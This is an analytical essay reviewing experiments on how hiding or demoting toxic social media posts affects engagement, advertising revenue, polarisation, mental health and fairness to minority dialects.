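Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, directly tested whether toxic posts keep people on a platform. In July 2022, they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at American adults, to install a browser extension. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants.

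The extension hid any text that Detoxify scored above 0.3, a low threshold. This usually took less than half a second, and the next post moved up to fill the gap, so people had little reason to notice. The extension hid 6.6% of the posts and comments that the platforms served, and the average toxicity score of what people saw fell by 73%.

The table gives the average effect per person per day, with the percentage change in brackets. "Uncertain" marks results with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1.

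| Measure | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
| Visits | No clear change | −1.4 (−24%) | −0.9 (−22%) |
| Posts and comments served | −16.5 (−23%) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Advertisements served | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%, uncertain) | – |
| Comment sections opened | −0.6 (−24%) | −0.6 (−13%) | – |
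| Likes, posts and similar actions | −0.5 (−10%, uncertain) | No clear change | +0.2 (+36%, uncertain) |
| Toxicity score of the user's own posts | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

The numbers of posts and advertisements served include those the extension hid, so they didn't fall just because hidden items were left out. On Facebook, the percentage drop in advertisements served was three times the drop in time spent, so a company that looked only at time spent would underestimate its losses.

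People opened fewer comment sections on both Facebook and Twitter, but the evidence that they liked or posted less is much weaker. Toxic posts may therefore interest many people who never react to them publicly. Studies that count only reshares and replies would miss this interest.

Much of the lost time went to competitors. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day, a rise of 22%, on 38 other sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly social media such as Reddit. The average falls on the three platforms add up to about 2.3 minutes. A platform may lose users to its rivals if it alone hides toxic posts, but it would probably lose less if they all did so, because users would have fewer places to go. Rizzi and Stalinski (2025) warn that regulation can push users towards less regulated sites, which limits its effect.

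Participants' own posts became less toxic, which suggests, as the researchers conclude, that toxicity is contagious. Part of the reason may simply be that people who see fewer insults have fewer to answer. Either way, hiding toxic posts from one person also reduces the toxicity that person's followers see.

The evidence of lost engagement is stronger for Facebook than for Twitter. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues combined all their measures into an index, which fell by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms, but they added several of these measures after planning the study. The narrower index they had planned fell by 0.032 standard deviations overall and showed no clear change on Twitter. When they calculated the margin of error by grouping each person's days together, the fall in the broader index became uncertain overall but remained significant on Facebook. In a revision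 dated May 2026, they still conclude that hiding toxic posts reduces time spent and advertising.

The experiment had no comparison group for whom the extension hid random posts, so some of the loss could come from disturbing the feed rather than from removing toxic posts. The extension also hid civil comments attached to toxic posts. The researchers reply that an earlier Facebook experiment showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources without reducing the time they spent on the site. That makes it less likely that disturbing the feed caused the loss, but hiding random posts would have been a better test.

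### Curiosity as a motive

To find out why toxic posts hold people's interest, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 4,120 American adults. Each participant transcribed two posts that looked like Facebook posts. The second was randomly chosen to be toxic or civil, and participants could click to read three comments below it. They earned nothing for clicking. On average, 34% of participants clicked, and those shown a toxic post were 6.1 percentage points more likely to do so than those shown a civil one.

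The researchers used two pairs of posts. In the first pair, one writer expressed hatred of Black people and the other of Mondays. The racist post increased clicks by 9.4 points. In the second pair, one post used a swear word and called the reader a moron, while the other called the reader "very misguided". The insult increased clicks by only 2.8 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Among people who had understood all the instructions, the increase was a clearer 6.9 points.

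The second pair is closer to the randomised test of wording described earlier, because both versions tell readers they are wrong. In the first pair, changing "Black people" to "Mondays" changes the subject as well as the tone. People may have clicked to see how others had responded to open racism, and a politely worded racist post might have made them just as curious.

The researchers didn't ask participants why they clicked, so curiosity is an interpretation. It fits the results better than the idea that people paid more attention to toxic posts, because nearly everyone in every group could later identify the post they had transcribed.

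Clicking also didn't mean that people enjoyed what they saw. Those who got the racist post rated the posts they had transcribed 24 out of 100 for entertainment, compared with 35 for those who got the post about Mondays. They also wanted $0.62 more to transcribe another 100 similar posts, although this difference was no longer statistically significant when participants from a pilot study were excluded. People found the insult slightly more entertaining than its civil version (39 against 34) and wanted about the same payment for either. A platform that treats clicks as a sign of satisfaction would misjudge the racist post in particular.

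### Why engagement rises near the policy line

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in November 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, and that this "seems to be true regardless of where we set our policy lines" (Facebook, 2018). Posts that come close to breaking the rules without doing so are known as borderline content.

A stricter limit on provocative posts removes the worst material, but authors who want reactions might still gain by going as far as the rules allow. Suppose posts are scored from 0 to 1 for how provocative they are, and the engagement rate is 2% for a mild post (0.2), 4% for a sharp one (0.6) and 6% for an insulting one (0.9). If the platform bans everything above 0.7, the insulting post disappears, but the sharp post then gets the most engagement.

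Zuckerberg therefore planned to demote borderline content, according to Packt Hub. If v(x) is the number of times the feed shows a post, its total number of reactions is

v(x) × g(x).

If the feed shows the mild post 10,000 times, the sharp one 5,000 times and the insulting one 2,000 times, they get 200, 200 and 120 reactions, so authors no longer gain by being more provocative. This works only if views fall by at least the same factor as the engagement rate rises. The demotion must also be gradual, because a sudden drop in views at x = 0.8 would create a new threshold, and posts just below it would get the most reactions.

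Zuckerberg based the claim on internal Facebook research that outsiders can't check, and the claim may not hold for every kind of hostile post. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied X in the summer of 2024 and found that the most hostile political posts got no more engagement than more moderate ones.

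### Reordering feeds instead of hiding posts

Piccardi and colleagues also tested moving hostile political posts down the feed. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A browser extension then demoted posts with at least four of these signs, whether or not they were rude. These made up about 11% of what participants normally saw, and participants could still find them by scrolling far enough.

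This part of the study had 727 participants, and the demotion lasted a week. Those with reordered feeds saw 91% fewer of the hostile posts than the control group. They felt less angry and sad while reading, and by the end they felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

No measure of engagement changed significantly, but the study was too small to rule out a real drop in engagement. The reshare rate was 38% lower with reordered feeds than in the control group (0.46% against 0.74%), and the like rate was 4.15% against 4.96%. *Science* published the final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

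*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X in a much larger experiment, from September 2024 to February 2025. The sample was 9,386 people who kept a browser extension for at least a week. One ranking raised posts and comments that showed, for example, compassion or reasoning, and lowered those with insults, attacks on identity or moral outrage. Another only raised the constructive ones. The remaining three added news from credible sources, or replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or were likely to appeal to both parties.

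Across all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Individually, only the ranking that lowered toxic posts and the one that added news had statistically significant effects on polarisation. The rankings reduced active time by an average of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X.

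The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", which is true of X but not quite of Facebook or Reddit. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on average (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The ranking that demoted toxic posts did not significantly worsen people's experiences, which is encouraging for moderation. However, that ranking also promoted constructive posts, so we can't credit the result to demotion alone.

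The same uncertainty affects an experiment on Bluesky in the eight weeks around the 2024 US election, described in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, one in chronological order, and one that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters while promoting constructive dialogue. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed. They may have liked seeing less of the very frequent posters, whether or not those posters were toxic.

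### Why the costs may differ

The experiments on hiding and reordering posts partly agree. People spent less time on Facebook in both the 2022 hiding experiment and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. On Twitter, hiding toxic posts had no clear effect on time spent, while reordering posts increased it. The effect on time spent may therefore depend as much on the platform as on the method.

Even so, there are good reasons to expect platforms to lose less by reordering toxic posts than by hiding them. Readers curious about an argument can still find it further down. Hiding a toxic comment may also remove its replies, leaving little for a reader who opened the comments to follow a quarrel. Reordering can also put something interesting in the demoted post's place, as several of the rankings by Stray and colleagues did.

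The methods also targeted different posts. Detoxify flags friendly swearing and crude jokes, which people may enjoy, while Piccardi and colleagues demoted only political hostility. They demoted about 11% of the feed, whereas the hiding experiment removed 7% of content on Twitter, so the number of posts can't explain the difference in lost engagement. Engagement probably depends more on how far a change ignores people's tastes. Time spent fell by 35% with the random feeds in Kalra's experiment.

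The increase in time spent suggests that X's earlier ranking did not maximize it, perhaps because X gave so much weight to replies. That would fit Bier's statement that the reply predictor was the main source of ragebait. To properly compare how much platforms lose by hiding posts and by demoting them, researchers would have to hide a set of posts from one random group of users and demote the same kinds of posts for another.

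### Facebook's change to political posts

A platform can also make hostile posts less prominent without judging their wording, by changing which reactions count in its ranking. In 2021, Facebook began to remove predicted comments and shares from its ranking of political posts. That August, it described the change as putting less emphasis on these predictions and more on how likely people were to give a post negative feedback.

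It was sensible to remove comments and shares as ranking signals, because hostile posts have their largest advantage on those two measures. In the study of Congress by Kistner and colleagues, attacks on the other party raised comments and shares on Facebook far more than they raised likes. A ranking that relied on likes would still favour the attacks, but by much less.

Leaving predicted replies out of the score can reverse the order of two posts. In the earlier example with X's weights, the hostile post scored higher, but without those replies the civil post would score 0.027 and the hostile one −0.087.

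This approach also lowers the ranking of posts that start useful discussions. If a parent asks neighbours what they think about closing a school, the post is meant to get comments, but predicted comments would no longer help people see it. Facebook's announcement gave no figures for the effect on hostile posts or on time spent, so we can't say what Facebook lost by making the change. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would treat political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts, so the 2021 rules don't describe the current feed.

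### Whether advertisers make up the difference

Lost views need not mean lost revenue if advertisers will pay more to appear on a more civil platform. If the number of advertisements shown falls by a fraction f, the price of each one must rise by

1 / (1 − f) − 1

to keep revenue the same. With the falls in the hiding experiment, prices would have to rise by about 37% on Facebook but only 6% on Twitter. At 2022 prices of $6.72 per thousand advertisements on Facebook and $1.74 on Twitter, the losses work out at about 65 cents per Facebook user over the six weeks and 4 cents per Twitter user.

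After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, many advertisers said they were worried about appearing beside offensive posts. According to figures cited by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the average price of a thousand advertisements fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. They take this as a sign that advertisers may not respond much to toxicity.

That 61% fall was still about ten times the 6% in question. If even a tenth of it was a reaction to hostile posts, Twitter could have roughly broken even by hiding them. But the purchase changed much else about the company, and the later recovery suggests that any boycott was temporary. Advertisers are much less likely to cover the loss on Facebook, where prices would need to rise by 37%.

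Advertisers also can't react to problems they don't know about. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite research showing that companies often don't know their advertisements appear near misinformation, and the same may be true of toxic posts. When advertisers do complain, a platform can move their advertisements away from toxic posts instead of limiting the posts, which protects the brands but not users.

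### Short-term and long-term engagement

Experiments that last a few weeks mainly measure how much existing users scroll. They leave out people who have already quit because of abuse and those who might join if there were less of it. A platform could gain overall even if people spent less time on it each day, provided they remained users for longer.

Suppose a user spends m minutes a month on a platform, and a fraction c of users leave each month. The average user stays for 1/c months, so their total time is

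m / c.

If hiding toxic posts reduces m by 9.2%, as on Facebook, the total stays the same if c also falls by 9.2%, for example from 5% to 4.54%. Among the 391 people for whom the extension hid toxic posts, about two fewer would then leave each month. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the experiment can't show whether Facebook would lose in the long run.

The loss of engagement stayed about the same throughout the six weeks, with no sign that people were getting used to cleaner feeds. But Stray and colleagues suggest that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so their six-month experiment is a better guide to lasting effects. Like the feed experiments described earlier, neither experiment could show how people who write posts would respond if everyone's feed changed.

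In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, with one group of participants in 2024 and another in 2025. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect. Platforms that limit toxic posts therefore may not be able to count on users feeling better and staying longer as a result.

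People who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds also became lonelier, and their mental health suffered more if much of their feed came from ordinary people instead of large accounts. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear party affiliation came from the reader's own side, so people may have lost touch with what their friends and allies were angry about. The result is surprising enough to need replication, especially since the analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled. Dropout rates were similar with and without hiding, however. If the result holds, a platform that hides friends' toxic posts may drive away some of its users.

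### Legitimate anger and minority dialects

Demoting posts by toxicity score can punish people who have good reason to be angry. Suppose a council hides that its water is unsafe. A resident who writes "You idiots poisoned our kids" will probably get a high score, while the council's polite denial gets a low one. The feed would then show the denial to more people than the complaint. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* raises a similar worry, that removing toxic posts can distort the wider discussion.

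Limiting toxic posts can also penalize civil posts written in minority dialects. If most raters don't speak a dialect, they may mistake its ordinary or affectionate expressions for insults, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn to make the same mistake. Suppose two groups each write 950 civil posts, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of one group's posts and 6% of the other's. The platform will demote 19 civil posts by the first group and 57 by the second. The people who wrote them may never find out, because their posts stay up but reach fewer people.

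One reply is that toxic posts also silence people, since they are by definition likely to drive others out of a discussion. This is a fair point about the targets of abuse, but the experiment that hid toxic posts gives it little support. Participants who saw fewer toxic posts did not clearly post more on Facebook or Twitter, and they posted less from phones on Twitter. However, the experiment could not include people whom abuse had already driven away.

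The evidence is better against the fear that limiting toxic posts would push whole subjects out of view. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues sorted what people saw in the 2022 experiment into 26 topics. Hiding toxic posts caused small but statistically significant increases in the shares of two topics (personal finance, and films and television) and no significant change in the others, including politics and law. However, one side of an argument can lose readers even if the topic keeps its share of the feed, so this finding doesn't resolve the council example.

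A classifier with a narrower target, such as the one Piccardi and colleagues used, would probably leave the resident's complaint alone, because the complaint attacks a council's conduct without showing several signs of partisan or antidemocratic hostility. But such a classifier can still make mistakes. Someone who accuses a politician of trying to overturn an election may be giving an accurate warning, and a platform that treats this as partisan hostility would be taking a side.

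To check whether its classifier mistakes dialects for toxicity, a platform can ask people who speak them to label a sample of posts, then compare how often it demotes civil posts by different groups. If one group's rate is higher, the platform can retrain the classifier or raise the threshold for demoting posts until the rates are similar. A higher threshold would also let more abuse through, including abuse aimed at the same group.

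The mental health study suggests two gentler alternatives to hiding toxic posts. Platforms could label the posts and let readers decide whether to open them, or moderate ordinary people's posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions. Either could spare friends who swear at each other. But a label may also attract curious readers, and lighter rules for ordinary accounts would do little to protect someone whose abuser has only 40 followers.
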